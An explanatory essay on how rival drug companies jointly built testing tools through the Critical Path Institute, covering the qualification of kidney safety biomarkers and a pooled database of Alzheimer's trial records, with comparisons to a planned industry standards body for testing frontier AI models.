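# Precompetitive consortia for evaluation science, from the Critical Path Institute to AI

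## Why competitors build testing tools together

Precompetitive research is work that rival companies do jointly because its results help all of them and do not decide whose product wins. In medicine, much of it concerns testing. Since the mid-2000s, competing drug companies have pooled money, laboratory methods and patient records to build tools for testing all their drugs, many of them through the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit founded in 2005. A rival could learn a lot from a failed safety test or a set of trial records, so why would companies share them, and would AI companies do the same?

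On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). All three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing AI models before release and is patterned on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such a body needs tests that all its members trust, a problem drug companies have been working on for twenty years.

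### Terms from drug development

*The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development* (Barrett, 2023) describes precompetitive collaboration as competitors solving a shared problem whose solution gives none of them an advantage. One example is a laboratory test that detects early kidney damage in rats. Every drug company has to look for such damage, and knowing how to find it does not tell anyone which compound will sell. Janet Woodcock, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), similarly wrote that this research improves tools and techniques and does not develop "a specific product", as quoted in the company blog post *Precompetitive Collaboration*.

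The line between precompetitive and competitive work is less clear in practice. At a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011), one speaker said that basic biology, the understanding of disease and even patients' responses to drugs could be precompetitive. Responses to a drug are very close to the product itself, so companies have to decide where the line falls for each project. Precompetitive collaboration also happens outside medicine, and *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* describes the software industry as already known for it.

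A consortium is a group of organisations working on a shared problem under a common agreement, often with a neutral host. In the FDA's *Importance of Partnerships and Consortia Transcript*, Woodcock says the members are usually companies, universities, patient groups and government, with at least one nonprofit that can convene the rest. One of Woodcock's examples is the Coalition Against Major Diseases, which pools clinical trial data to model how Alzheimer's disease progresses.

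Evaluation science is the study of how to test a product so that the result means what people take it to mean. Woodcock and Woosley (2008), in *The FDA Critical Path Initiative and Its Influence on New Drug Development*, call the drug version "evaluative science" and argue that it had barely advanced in three decades. For example, toxicologists had long checked for kidney damage by measuring creatinine and urea nitrogen, two substances that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In a set of slides, *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements*, Raymond Woosley (2010), then head of C-Path, pointed out that these tests were 105 years old and did not detect subtle injury from drugs. A normal creatinine reading therefore did not mean that a drug had left the kidney unharmed.

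Creatinine is a biomarker, which the FDA's *Transcript Biomarker Terminology* defines as a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease or response to a treatment. Its everyday examples are blood pressure and blood glucose. Biomarkers are one kind of drug development tool. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs* describes these tools as methods, materials or measures that could make drug development easier. A questionnaire on which asthma patients rate their own symptoms or an animal model of a disease can also be a drug development tool.

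Qualification is a regulator's formal conclusion that drug developers and reviewers can rely on a tool for a specific purpose under specific conditions, which together are called its context of use. The FDA's *Context of Use Transcript* gives the example of total kidney volume, measured on a scan, in an inherited disease that fills the kidneys with cysts. The FDA qualified the measure, combined with age and a standard estimate of kidney function, for choosing trial patients whose disease is likely to worsen. Using kidney volume to prove that a drug works would be a different context of use and would need its own evidence. A company may also use an unqualified biomarker if it persuades reviewers in its own application, as the FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program* explains. But once a tool is qualified, any company can use it in the same context without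 arguing the case again.

### How companies test drugs and AI models

A drug candidate first goes through laboratory and animal studies, mainly to look for toxicity. Phase 1 trials then give it to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to find doses they tolerate. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in a larger group of patients, and phase 3 tests the benefit in hundreds or thousands. If the company thinks its evidence is sufficient, it then asks the regulator for permission to sell the drug. Woodcock and Woosley estimate that 70 to 90 percent of candidates fail in clinical trials, that about half of those that reach phase 3 fail there, and that each success requires an investment of 800 million dollars or more. Many trials randomly assign patients to receive the drug or to join the placebo arm, a comparison group that receives no active drug. Placebo records are unusually easy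 to share because they show how the disease progresses without revealing how the company's own compound performed.

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. It begins with tasks, such as a few hundred faulty programs to repair or a list of requests that a safe system should refuse. The test setup specifies the wording of the instructions, the software the system may use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. Scoring turns the outcome into a number. A computer can check repaired code by running it, while free text usually needs a human expert or a second AI model as grader. The same model can score quite differently if the tester allows it more time or better tools, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the setup.

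Developers run most of these tests on their own models. Universities and nonprofits such as METR run others, as do government bodies such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some people planning the new industry body doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests, according to 李's Chinese-language news article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The planners had not yet decided whether the new body should test models itself.

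### Why no one builds the tool alone

Better testing tools would help drug companies, yet the industry was still using century-old kidney tests. The FDA's explanation, which Woodcock and Woosley repeat, was that "no one is charged" with improving the science of drug development. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, pays for new biology, and universities pursue the research that gets funded. Companies work on products. The FDA had neither the mandate nor the budget to do this work. It held the world's largest collection of animal test data with matching human trial data, but most of it was in a form that nobody could use for wider research.

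A company that develops a tool alone pays the full cost, but once the FDA qualifies the tool, every competitor can use it. The FDA says that developing a tool often takes more resources than a single organisation has. Makers of diagnostic tests also have little reason to do the work, since, as Woodcock and Woosley note, their returns seldom justify large clinical trials.

Many companies kept their testing tools private, but a private tool carries little weight with the regulator. In *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), carried in Drug Discovery Online, the FDA said that companies' in-house safety tests were of limited value to it because no independent party had validated them. Even a very rich company needs somebody else to try its method, because the company has an interest in the method's success and a method that works in one laboratory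 may fail in the next.

European figures fit this account. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* reports 77 procedures between 2008 and 2020 in which applicants sought qualification of a biomarker or advice towards it. Companies started 36 of them, and 20 of those 36 each related to a particular drug development programme. So companies do go to regulators alone, but more often than not for a particular drug. The count does not include general tools that companies considered and dropped.

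In a hypothetical example, ten companies would each gain 3 million dollars from a new testing tool that costs 10 million to build and that all ten can use once it exists. Together they would gain 30 million, so the tool is worth building, but a company acting alone would spend 10 million to gain 3 million. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars for different numbers of paying companies, assuming they split the cost equally and the tool gets built.

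| Companies that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −7.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | (none) |

If all ten pay, each comes out 2 million ahead. If one drops out, the other nine still gain 1.9 million each by continuing, so they continue, and the company that left gains 3 million instead of 2 million. Economists call this free-riding. A second company then has the same reason to leave, then a third, until four remain. None of those four gains by leaving, because the other three would lose money by continuing, so the project would end and the company that left would get nothing. Four companies are enough to build the tool, but each of the ten would rather be among the six that don't pay, and if they all hold out, nobody builds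 it.

The ten companies could try to agree that the tool goes ahead only if everyone pays. That would work if they all believed it, but if one refused, the other nine could still profit from building the tool and would have good reason to go ahead. They could also keep the tool from non-members. Barrett classifies collaborations partly by whether their outputs are open or restricted, and restricting the output does prevent free-riding. But for drug tools it would defeat much of the purpose, because the FDA makes qualified tools public.

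Membership can also bring benefits that outsiders do not get. Barrett thinks companies that wait for others lose more than they imagine, chiefly the working relationships that grow out of a joint project. Barrett offers no measurements and is partly arguing for taking part. In the example, when all ten companies pay, each gives up 1 million dollars by staying in. Staying is still the better choice for a company if what its scientists learn from the other nine, or a say in which tests the regulator will recommend, is worth more than that to it.

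The example also leaves out rivalry. It assumes that one company's gain doesn't hurt the others, which is roughly what "precompetitive" means. A company that already had a good private tool would have less reason to help build a shared one, which would add little to its own work and help its competitors catch up. How far this applies to leading AI developers depends on what each would gain or lose from a shared tool.

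### Money, methods, data and results

"Sharing" covers several quite different acts, and a company may be happy with one and refuse another.

Money is the simplest contribution, because a company can pay without revealing anything about its products. Woosley's slides show drug companies paying consortium fees for research alongside grants from government and foundations. The Critical Path Institute reports that 54 percent of its funding, about 19.4 million dollars, comes from the FDA and its parent department. If government paid the same share of the 10 million dollars in the example, two companies could cover the remaining 4.6 million and still come out ahead.

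The companies in the 2006 safety consortium agreed to disclose the details of their in-house tests and to try one another's, according to Drug Discovery Online. Sharing these methods gives away know-how, but a competitor can run the tests on its own compounds without learning anything about anyone else's. The equivalent for AI would be sharing the test setup and scoring rules.

Test results are more sensitive than the tests themselves because a bad result can expose a weak product, but they also provide much of the value of sharing. Woodcock and Woosley observed that industry scientists found it rewarding to tell competitors about their experiences, "especially their failures". For an AI developer, sharing results can mean telling others that its model failed a safety test, or how often it failed.

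Data are the underlying records, meaning each patient's scores at each visit or, in AI, the test tasks and the full transcripts of what a model did. Whoever holds them can run analyses that the original owner never thought of, so they are the most useful thing to receive and often the most worrying to give. Drug companies partly avoided this problem by sharing placebo and control records, the clinical data that Woosley lists for the Alzheimer's coalition. AI developers have no obvious equivalent, because every transcript records the behaviour of somebody's product. Sharing test tasks also carries a risk that sharing kidney tests does not, because a developer that has the questions can train its model on them.

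## The FDA's Critical Path Initiative and the first shared safety tests, 2004 to 2010

The effort to replace the drug industry's old testing tools began with the FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (March 2004), a report on why so few new medicines were reaching patients. Applications for new drugs had been falling since 2000, although research spending was growing and scientists had recently sequenced the human genome. According to the report, a compound entering phase 1 trials had about an 8 percent chance of reaching the market, down from a historical rate of about 14 percent. Launching a drug took 55 percent more investment than it had five years earlier. The success rates are rough estimates because the FDA took them from a business magazine instead of calculating them from its own files.

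The FDA blamed the science used to test drugs. Researchers had become much better at discovering candidate drugs, but developers still judged them with "the tools and concepts of the last century". A company with weak tests may learn that a compound is harmful or useless only after paying for large trials. One drug company estimated that liver damage alone had cost it more than 2 billion dollars in failed trials over a decade. Consultants estimated that predicting failures 10 percent better before human trials would save 100 million dollars per drug. Weak tests can also lead a company to abandon a compound that people could have taken safely, because of an alarming result in animals.

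The FDA rejected calls to simply lower its safety standards, pointing out that they were so cautious partly because the tests were poor. A regulator that can't tell how dangerous a drug is has to leave a wide margin of safety.

Some shared tools had already worked. For HIV drugs, the FDA had brought together the organisations that held the data and analysed the records with them. It then accepted immune-cell counts, and later the amount of virus in the blood, as evidence that a drug worked. Some HIV drugs went from first human use to the market in three and a half years. Digital mammography was closer to a joint project between rivals. A trial to show that digital images were more accurate than film needed about 40,000 patients, too many for any one manufacturer. The FDA proposed that four manufacturers each study 10,000 patients under the same protocol. The National Cancer Institute agreed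 to conduct the trial and split the costs with them, and each manufacturer could use the results for its own machine.

In March 2006 the FDA published the Critical Path Opportunities List, the research priorities it had promised two years earlier. According to C-Path, the list had 76 entries under six topics, including biomarker qualification, better toxicology, common data standards and computer simulation of trials. Woodcock and Woosley argued that no organisation was responsible for improving these tools. If so, someone had to bring together the organisations that each had part of what was needed. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that the FDA intended consortia to do much of the work.

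### A neutral host in Tucson

C-Path was a year old when the list came out. It had a memorandum of understanding with the FDA when it opened in Tucson, Arizona. C-Path's *20 Years of Improving Lives. Together* credits the nonprofit's start to the FDA, the University of Arizona, Science Foundation Arizona, the Flinn Foundation, and local businesses and residents. It names no drug company among them, although companies later paid consortium fees.

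The companies and the FDA each had reasons to want an outsider in charge. A drug company running the project would have been comparing its own methods with its competitors', and they might not have trusted the results. The FDA would have had to judge evidence from a project it managed. It also knew a great deal about why drugs failed from seeing every company's trials, but most of that information was confidential. Woosley, who had led health sciences at the University of Arizona before becoming C-Path's president, told the Arizona Daily Star that it had "always been the regulators and the regulated". C-Path could collect results from several companies and submit them to the regulators as one package.

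The first such project was the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which the FDA and C-Path announced on 16 March 2006, the same day as the Opportunities List. The announcement carried by Drug Discovery Online mentions five companies, while the Arizona Daily Star and Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA joins forces with pharma companies to target safety issues* (2006) give eight. The consortium soon grew, with 16 companies in its kidney working group by 2008, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, and 17 in the whole consortium, according to a 2010 press release from Nature Biotechnology. Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche, GlaxoSmithKline, AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly all had scientists in the kidney group.

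Members had agreed to exchange and try out their in-house tests for kidney, muscle and liver damage. C-Path would then submit the results to the FDA, which advised the consortium but was not a member. According to Manufacturing Chemist, the aim was to work out which of these tests the FDA should recommend to everyone.

### Why the old kidney tests missed early damage

Kidney damage was an expensive problem for all the members. At a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009), Merck said kidney damage was the second most common reason for losing a drug candidate, after liver damage. Toxicologists can find the damage in rats by killing them and examining kidney tissue under a microscope. In drug trials, doctors rely instead on blood levels of creatinine and urea nitrogen.

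Muscles release creatinine into the blood at a fairly steady rate and the kidneys filter it out. If filtration halves, the creatinine level roughly doubles once it has settled. Smaller losses can be hard to detect. If a person's usual reading is 0.8 milligrams per decilitre, losing a third of their filtration would raise it to about 1.2, which many laboratories would still report as normal. Kidneys also have spare capacity, so a drug can injure a lot of tissue before filtration falls at all. After a sudden injury, creatinine may take a day or two to reflect the full loss of filtration. Urea nitrogen has similar weaknesses and also rises with dehydration or a high-protein diet.

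A drug that damages rats' kidneys may still be harmless to people at a useful dose, but if it isn't, the company has no good way to notice. The Institute of Medicine's workshop report estimates that only 40 to 60 percent of toxic effects in animals predict toxicity in human trials, and says that companies may suspend a drug before anyone knows whether the animal result applies to people. The HIV drug efavirenz killed kidney cells in rats but not in monkeys or humans. Scientists traced the difference to a breakdown product found only in rats, and the drug went on to help many patients. Companies often drop a compound when they can't find such an explanation.

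The consortium looked for proteins in urine that would reveal kidney damage earlier. According to the FDA's review team, it considered 22 candidates but had too little data on many of them, and submitted seven. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) describes how each one changes when the kidney is injured.

The kidney filters blood through tiny structures called glomeruli, and the filtered fluid then passes along tubules whose cells take back what the body needs. Albumin and other blood proteins appear in urine when the filters leak or the tubules fail to recover them. Cystatin C and β2-microglobulin are small enough to pass through healthy filters, but healthy tubules take them back, so high levels in urine suggest that the tubules are damaged or overloaded. Healthy kidneys make very little kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1),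 but injured tubule cells make a lot of it and shed part of it into the urine. Clusterin also rises after injury, while trefoil factor 3 falls. Merck had studied trefoil factor 3 extensively in-house, but the consortium gave the FDA little background on it.

### Comparing urine with tissue

The evidence came from 43 rat studies: 19 by Novartis, 20 by Merck and 4 by the FDA's own scientists, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009). Novartis used eight compounds that damage kidneys and two that do not. Merck used eleven that do and nine that do not, and the FDA used four, all of which damage kidneys. The companies included compounds that do not damage kidneys to check whether a marker also rose when a drug damaged another organ. Only two compounds, the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin, were tested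 at all three sites.

*Kidney Injury Molecule-1 Outperforms Traditional Biomarkers of Kidney Injury* (Vaidya, Ozer and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure for 17 of these and related studies. In a typical Novartis study, 72 male rats received a compound at one of three daily doses and 24 received only the liquid used to deliver it. The researchers collected urine overnight. At each of four time points, they took blood from six rats in every group, killed them and examined a slice of kidney. Pathologists scored the damage from 0 for none to 5 for severe, using a vocabulary the consortium had agreed on. The researchers then checked which urine or blood test best matched the score for the same animal.

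They measured the match with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose three injured rats have KIM-1 readings of 1.5, 4 and 30 times normal, and four uninjured rats have readings of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. If a laboratory treats any reading above 1.8 as a sign of injury, it catches two of the three injured rats (a sensitivity of 67 percent) and correctly clears three of the four uninjured ones (a specificity of 75 percent). Moving the threshold can change either number. The ROC curve plots the share of injured animals caught against the share of uninjured animals wrongly flagged at every possible threshold.

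The area under the curve sums this up in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen injured rat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one. The example has 12 pairs of injured and uninjured rats, and the injured rat has the higher reading in 11 of them, so the area is 11/12, or 0.92. A perfect test scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The table gives Vaidya and colleagues' published results for tubule damage. For the detection rates, they set each threshold so that about one uninjured rat in twenty would cause a false alarm. "Slightest damage" means a tissue score of 1.

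| Test | Site | Area under the curve | Injured rats detected | Detected with slightest damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIM-1 in urine | Novartis | 0.91 | 79% | 71% |
| Urea nitrogen in blood | Novartis | 0.79 | 52% | 48% |
| Creatinine in blood | Novartis | 0.73 | 44% | 29% |
| KIM-1 in urine | Merck | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| Urea nitrogen in blood | Merck | 0.90 | 71% | 45% |
| Creatinine in blood | Merck | 0.85 | 68% | 20% |

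KIM-1 had its biggest advantage when damage was slight, which is when a warning is most useful. It also stayed flat in rats with liver or heart damage, whereas creatinine rose in one group that had been given a liver poison but had healthy kidneys. KIM-1 was weaker with furosemide, which damages a later part of the tubule, and it missed slight damage in 14 rats. Other markers were better at detecting damage to the kidney's filters. According to the European Medicines Agency, cystatin C had an area under the curve of 0.90 for filter damage in the Novartis studies, compared with 0.55 for creatinine, although only 41 rats had such damage.

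The KIM-1 thresholds at the two sites were also nearly the same, at 1.87 times the control level at Novartis and 1.89 times at Merck. The companies had used different strains of rat and different study designs, so this is good evidence that the test could work in more than one laboratory. The two sets of measurements were not fully independent, though. Merck had its KIM-1 samples measured at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and Novartis used a commercial laboratory with antibodies from Joseph Bonventre, a Harvard scientist who had worked on both assays. Blank and colleagues also pointed out that the two sites never measured portions of the same urine sample.

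The other six markers had even less cross-checking. Only Novartis supplied rat data on clusterin, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin and total protein, and only Merck did so for albumin and trefoil factor 3. The members had promised in 2006 to test one another's methods, but KIM-1 was the only new marker in this submission with results from more than one site.

### The reviewers' objections

The consortium sent its first package to the FDA and the European agency on 15 June 2007. On 12 July its scientists met reviewers from both agencies and from Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency. The reviewers asked for more statistics, results for each animal, and proof that the urine tests were accurate. The consortium sent eight further submissions by late November. Two of the disagreements affected how well the markers appeared to perform.

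The consortium preferred to leave out rats that had received a kidney poison but had clean tissue slides. Its scientists argued that high KIM-1 in such a rat might reflect real damage that was too early to see or lay outside the slice, since the pathologist usually looked at a single section of one kidney. The FDA's reviewers agreed that this was possible, but they saw no adequate evidence that a high reading predicted later damage and counted these readings as false alarms.

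In the Novartis studies, the choice affected 324 of 739 rats. Including them lowered KIM-1's area under the curve from 0.91 to 0.88 and creatinine's from 0.73 to 0.72, so KIM-1 was still clearly better. The effect on how a laboratory would use the test was larger. Vaidya and colleagues estimated that including these rats roughly doubled the level of KIM-1 that should count as a sign of injury, to 3.9 times normal.

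The more serious objection was that the pathologists scoring the slides knew which dose each rat had received. This is normal in drug safety work, where pathologists compare treated animals with controls to spot subtle harm. But it can bias the scores when they are used to judge a biomarker. A pathologist who expects damage in a high-dose rat may score a doubtful slide as injured, and the same rat is likely to have high KIM-1.

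The FDA's reviewers suggested that Merck and Novartis exchange slides. Instead, the consortium hired an outside pathologist at the research institute SRI International to re-read 256 slides from the cisplatin and gentamicin studies. However, Novartis did not shuffle or relabel its slides, Merck only partly shuffled its slides, and the pathologist used a different scoring scale from the one the consortium had requested.

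The readings differed a lot. The SRI pathologist found at least some damage in 53 of the 57 rats in which Novartis had found none. Under the outside reading, KIM-1's area on the Novartis slides fell from 0.95 to 0.82, while creatinine's fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Bias may explain part of the larger drop for KIM-1, but slide quality, labelling and the different scale could also have contributed. KIM-1 still beat the old tests on both companies' slides, but on Merck's slides albumin performed about as well as creatinine and urea nitrogen or slightly worse, so the claim that albumin was better rested on the company's own reading.

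I would trust the ranking of KIM-1 above creatinine more than the exact scores in the published table.

### What the regulators accepted

The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee adopted a favourable opinion in April 2008, and the agency's *Final Report on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2008) followed on 23 May. In June the FDA and the European agency announced that they would consider results from the seven markers when assessing new drugs. This was the first time a group of drug companies had jointly proposed new safety tests to them, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. Both agencies issued their final documents in January 2009. Japan's agency also qualified the markers, according to C-Path.

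The context of use was narrow. Companies could choose to measure the seven proteins in rats as extra evidence that a drug had caused sudden kidney injury. They still had to run the two blood tests and examine the tissue, so measuring the markers added to the cost of an animal study. The FDA's reviewers would decide case by case whether companies could use the markers in human trials, but they ruled out using them as the main test for kidney injury or as a reason to stop raising the dose.

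The European agency had similar reservations. The companies had often gathered their data in studies done before they planned the submission, and too few of those studies followed rats through recovery. Nobody yet knew whether a falling marker meant the kidney was healing, which a doctor monitoring a patient would need to know.

Vaidya and colleagues gave a more favorable account in 2010, writing that both agencies had qualified KIM-1 as a "highly sensitive and specific" marker. Their group included the discoverers of KIM-1 and employees of Merck and Novartis. The paper was one of ten on the seven markers in a special issue of Nature Biotechnology, according to the Flinn Foundation's *C-Path’s PSTC announces special issue of Nature Biotechnology* (2010). Publication allowed scientists outside the consortium to examine the results.

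The regulators had also been piloting their own review procedure. A group proposed a marker and a context of use, FDA reviewers decided whether to go ahead, and the two sides met to find gaps in the data before the full review. Blank and colleagues wanted future studies to hide the dose groups from the pathologists. They also asked for a standard data format, after companies had collected, stored and reported their samples in different ways. The FDA's role partly overlapped with the consortium's, since its own laboratory had supplied four of the KIM-1 studies that its reviewers were assessing. The reviewers did not rely on those four studies for the statistical comparison with the old tests.

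### What the companies gave and gained

Merck and Novartis contributed the most. According to Technology Networks, they had identified and tested the markers, then shared the findings with the other members. By sharing them, they gave up any head start they had from using the markers privately. They also let regulators examine results for individual animals and question their pathologists' work, which turned out to be uncomfortable.

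However, the companies revealed little about their products. Most of the compounds were well-known poisons or drugs already on the market, such as cisplatin, which was known to harm kidneys. One of Merck's compounds appears in the FDA's review only as "carbapenem A". The companies had also already paid for much of the work, because they were partly reusing earlier studies.

In return, qualification gave companies the right to use the seven markers in rats on agreed terms, which neither firm could easily have got by keeping the markers private. A company that adds an unfamiliar marker to a regulated study may get a worrying result that nobody knows how to interpret. Participants in the Institute of Medicine's workshop saw many such disincentives and few incentives.

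The other members gained the same right while contributing much less. They provided expertise to the working group, but none of the rat studies in the submission. Nonmembers also gained the right, so the project did not solve free-riding. It went ahead because two companies had enough data and enough reason to act. Unlike nonmembers, members saw the methods early and had a say in what the consortium proposed.

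A test for people would be more useful than one for animals, because a company could continue cautiously with a drug that had harmed rats and stop if the first volunteers showed signs of injury. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008), Woodcock said that year that she hoped the markers would lead to such tests, and that these might one day allow the approval of more powerful drugs. The companies were soon drafting a protocol for a clinical trial, according to the Pink Sheet's *Nephrotoxicity Biomarker Prepares For Clinic After FDA Blesses Animal Test*.

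In 2014 the FDA issued a letter encouraging companies to study two more urine markers, osteopontin and NGAL, in human trials. The *Letter of support for PSTC translational drug induced kidney injury DIKI biomarkers* (2014) says neither had yet been shown to detect kidney damage reliably earlier than the standard tests. In 2018 the FDA qualified a measure that combines six urine markers, its first qualification of a safety biomarker for use in people. C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* says the evidence came jointly from C-Path's consortium and the Biomarkers Consortium of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a nonprofit that raises private money for medical research.

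## Putting rival companies' trial records into one format, 2008 to 2013

The kidney consortium had worked with rats, but C-Path's next large project needed participants' records from drug companies' Alzheimer's trials. From 2002 to 2012, 99.6 percent of Alzheimer's drugs in development failed (Karpen, White and colleagues, *Effective Data Sharing as a Conduit for Advancing Medical Product Development*, 2021). According to *DC* (2010), an Alzforum news report on the project, when a drug failed, its trial data typically stayed with the company and the FDA, and nobody else learned from it.

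C-Path formed the Coalition Against Major Diseases (CAMD) in 2008 with a health policy centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to *Alzheimer’s disease patient groups derived from a multivariate analysis*. By June 2010 it had 12 drug companies and seven patient groups and foundations as members, with the FDA and the European Medicines Agency as advisers.

### Why placebo arms came first

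According to Karpen and colleagues, who all worked at C-Path, companies mainly worry that if they share trial data, someone might find a new problem with the drug's safety or effectiveness, or competitors might get the data. Sharing only the placebo arm largely addresses these worries, because those patients never took the experimental drug. A competitor might still learn something about how the company ran its trial.

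Placebo patients' records are still expensive to collect, because these patients need the same visits and tests as everyone else in a trial. According to the biotechnology writer Patricia Dimond, C-Path estimated that collecting new records on 6,000 patients would take more than six years and cost millions of dollars.

Placebo-group records are also scientifically useful. A trial can only show that a drug slows Alzheimer's if the patients who don't get the drug decline during the trial. Companies sometimes blamed a failed trial on a placebo group that hadn't declined enough, but Alzforum notes that a single trial's placebo group was often too small to support the claim. Pooling many placebo groups would show how patients normally decline. Some placebo patients were taking other treatments, though. In Pfizer's trial of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, all of them were taking donepezil, a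 standard Alzheimer's drug.

Leaving out most data from treated patients limited what companies could learn from each other's failed drugs. In 2010 Eli Lilly stopped its trials of semagacestat after patients taking it got worse. Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb had already been dropping compounds that acted on the same enzyme, and Alzforum suggests that their data might have saved Lilly millions. The useful warning would have come from patients who took those compounds, but CAMD collected little treatment data.

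### What the companies contributed

According to Alzforum, CAMD gave companies better access to regulators than any of them could get alone. A Pfizer scientist said the company could also now tell volunteers that their placebo records would help other researchers even if the drug failed.

The Coalition Against Major Diseases (CAMD) opened the database on 11 June 2010. Its *Public Release of Alzheimer's Clinical Trial Data By Pharmaceutical Researchers* announced data on more than 4,000 patients from 11 trials. In late November, however, the database held data on 3,600 patients from nine trials. Novartis had not yet sent the data from one trial and Pfizer was still transferring data from another, so the announcement had probably counted trials whose data companies had promised but not delivered. The table gives later totals from Alzforum's *New AD Data Standard* (2011), the Institute of Medicine's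 *Sharing Clinical Research Data* (2013) and Alzforum's *AD Trial Simulation Tool Receives Regulators’ Blessings* (2013).

| Date | Trials | Patients | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 9 | 3,600 | Abbott, AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer, Sanofi-Aventis |
| 2011 | 16 | over 4,900 | The same six, Eisai and one academic group |
| October 2012 | 22 | 6,100 | Nine companies |
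| 2013 | 24 | 6,500 | Nine companies and one academic group |

Half of the 12 member companies had therefore contributed by the end of the first year. CAMD's director, Marc Cantillon, said that companies "were not always willing to give us datasets", and most of what they gave came from older trials of drugs that treat symptoms. The coalition is now called Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease. The Critical Path Institute's *Critical Path For Alzheimer’s Disease (CPAD) Database* describes 12,811 patients from 36 trials. Roche, Genentech and Bristol-Myers Squibb belonged to CAMD at the launch, but none appears in its list of contributors. Members can use the database whether or not they have contributed, so they could free-ride here too.

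### Terms for contributors and users

Each company put the request through its own approval process and removed details that could identify patients. C-Path then removed further details to meet the "Safe Harbor" requirements of the US health privacy law, according to slides by its then chief executive (Compton, in *Coalition Against Major Diseases (CAMD) Alzheimer’s Clinical Trial Database*). Those requirements cover 18 kinds of identifier, including names and exact dates.

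C-Path used contracts called data contribution agreements to set the terms for sharing a company's records, as described in *Legal Considerations, Challenges and Solutions for Data Collaboration in the Pre-Competitive Setting* (Dayanim, Liwski and colleagues, 2017). A company could choose who saw all its records and who saw only the control arm. It could also delay sharing until a regulator had decided on the drug, until its own scientists had published, or until a fixed date. Karpen and colleagues add that contributors kept ownership of their data and could ask to review papers before publication. At a minimum, a company had to let C-Path pool the records and send them to regulators. These descriptions are from 2017 and 2021, and the 2010 contracts may have been simpler.

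Many companies already let outsiders view trial data through online portals, but often didn't let them copy anything out. View-only access is enough to check a company's analysis, but not to combine its patients' data with another company's.

Outside researchers had to apply for access, and more than 200 gained it in the first six months. One who applied in 2010 told Psychiatric News that he had to certify he would never try to identify a patient. By 2017 C-Path's terms also barred users from patenting inventions that came from the data and required them to cite the database in publications.

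C-Path also concealed which trial each set of records came from, so it can't give users the trial's protocol, and they have to work out from the scores how ill the patients were at the start. Some trials are still fairly easy to identify. In *Improved Utilization of ADAS-Cog Assessment Data Through Item Response Theory* (2014), Ueckert, Plan and colleagues give the number of patients in seven trials that they knew only by code. Each number matches exactly one named trial on C-Path's current list.

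### A common format

C-Path's Raymond Woosley told Dimond that the pooled data did not even show the patients' average age, because investigators had recorded age in different ways. Rebecca Kush, then head of the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), told the Institute of Medicine's workshop that some trials coded male and female as 1 and 0, others as 1 and 2, and others as M and F.

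CDISC is a nonprofit that has developed data standards for medical research since 1997. These are agreed formats and definitions that let people combine records from different sources. CDISC's main format for trial results, the Study Data Tabulation Model, specifies a set of tables, the columns in each and the rules for filling them in. For example, one table holds age and sex, and another holds questionnaire scores. The FDA had encouraged companies to use the format since 2004, but it mainly covered safety data and left out the tests specific to each disease.

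CAMD asked CDISC to help fill that gap for Alzheimer's. In September 2011, CDISC published the resulting standard, its first for a particular disease. A second version in 2013 added brain scans and more detail on spinal fluid tests. *Accelerating drug development for Alzheimer’s disease through the use of data standards* (Neville, Kopko and colleagues, 2017) describes how clinicians and data specialists drew a diagram of each measurement, including anything that could affect the result, and then turned the diagram into columns. Outside experts, and later the public, reviewed the draft.

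The most important measurement was the ADAS-Cog, a set of tasks and ratings covering memory, language and related skills. In its usual 11-item form, scores run from 0 to 70, with higher scores meaning worse impairment. Neville and colleagues compared seven companies' forms and found that they differed, although people had assumed that such a widely used test was uniform. Four companies used 13 items, two used 12 and one used 11. The order of the items also differed, and the word lists varied between trials.

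### Combining two invented trials

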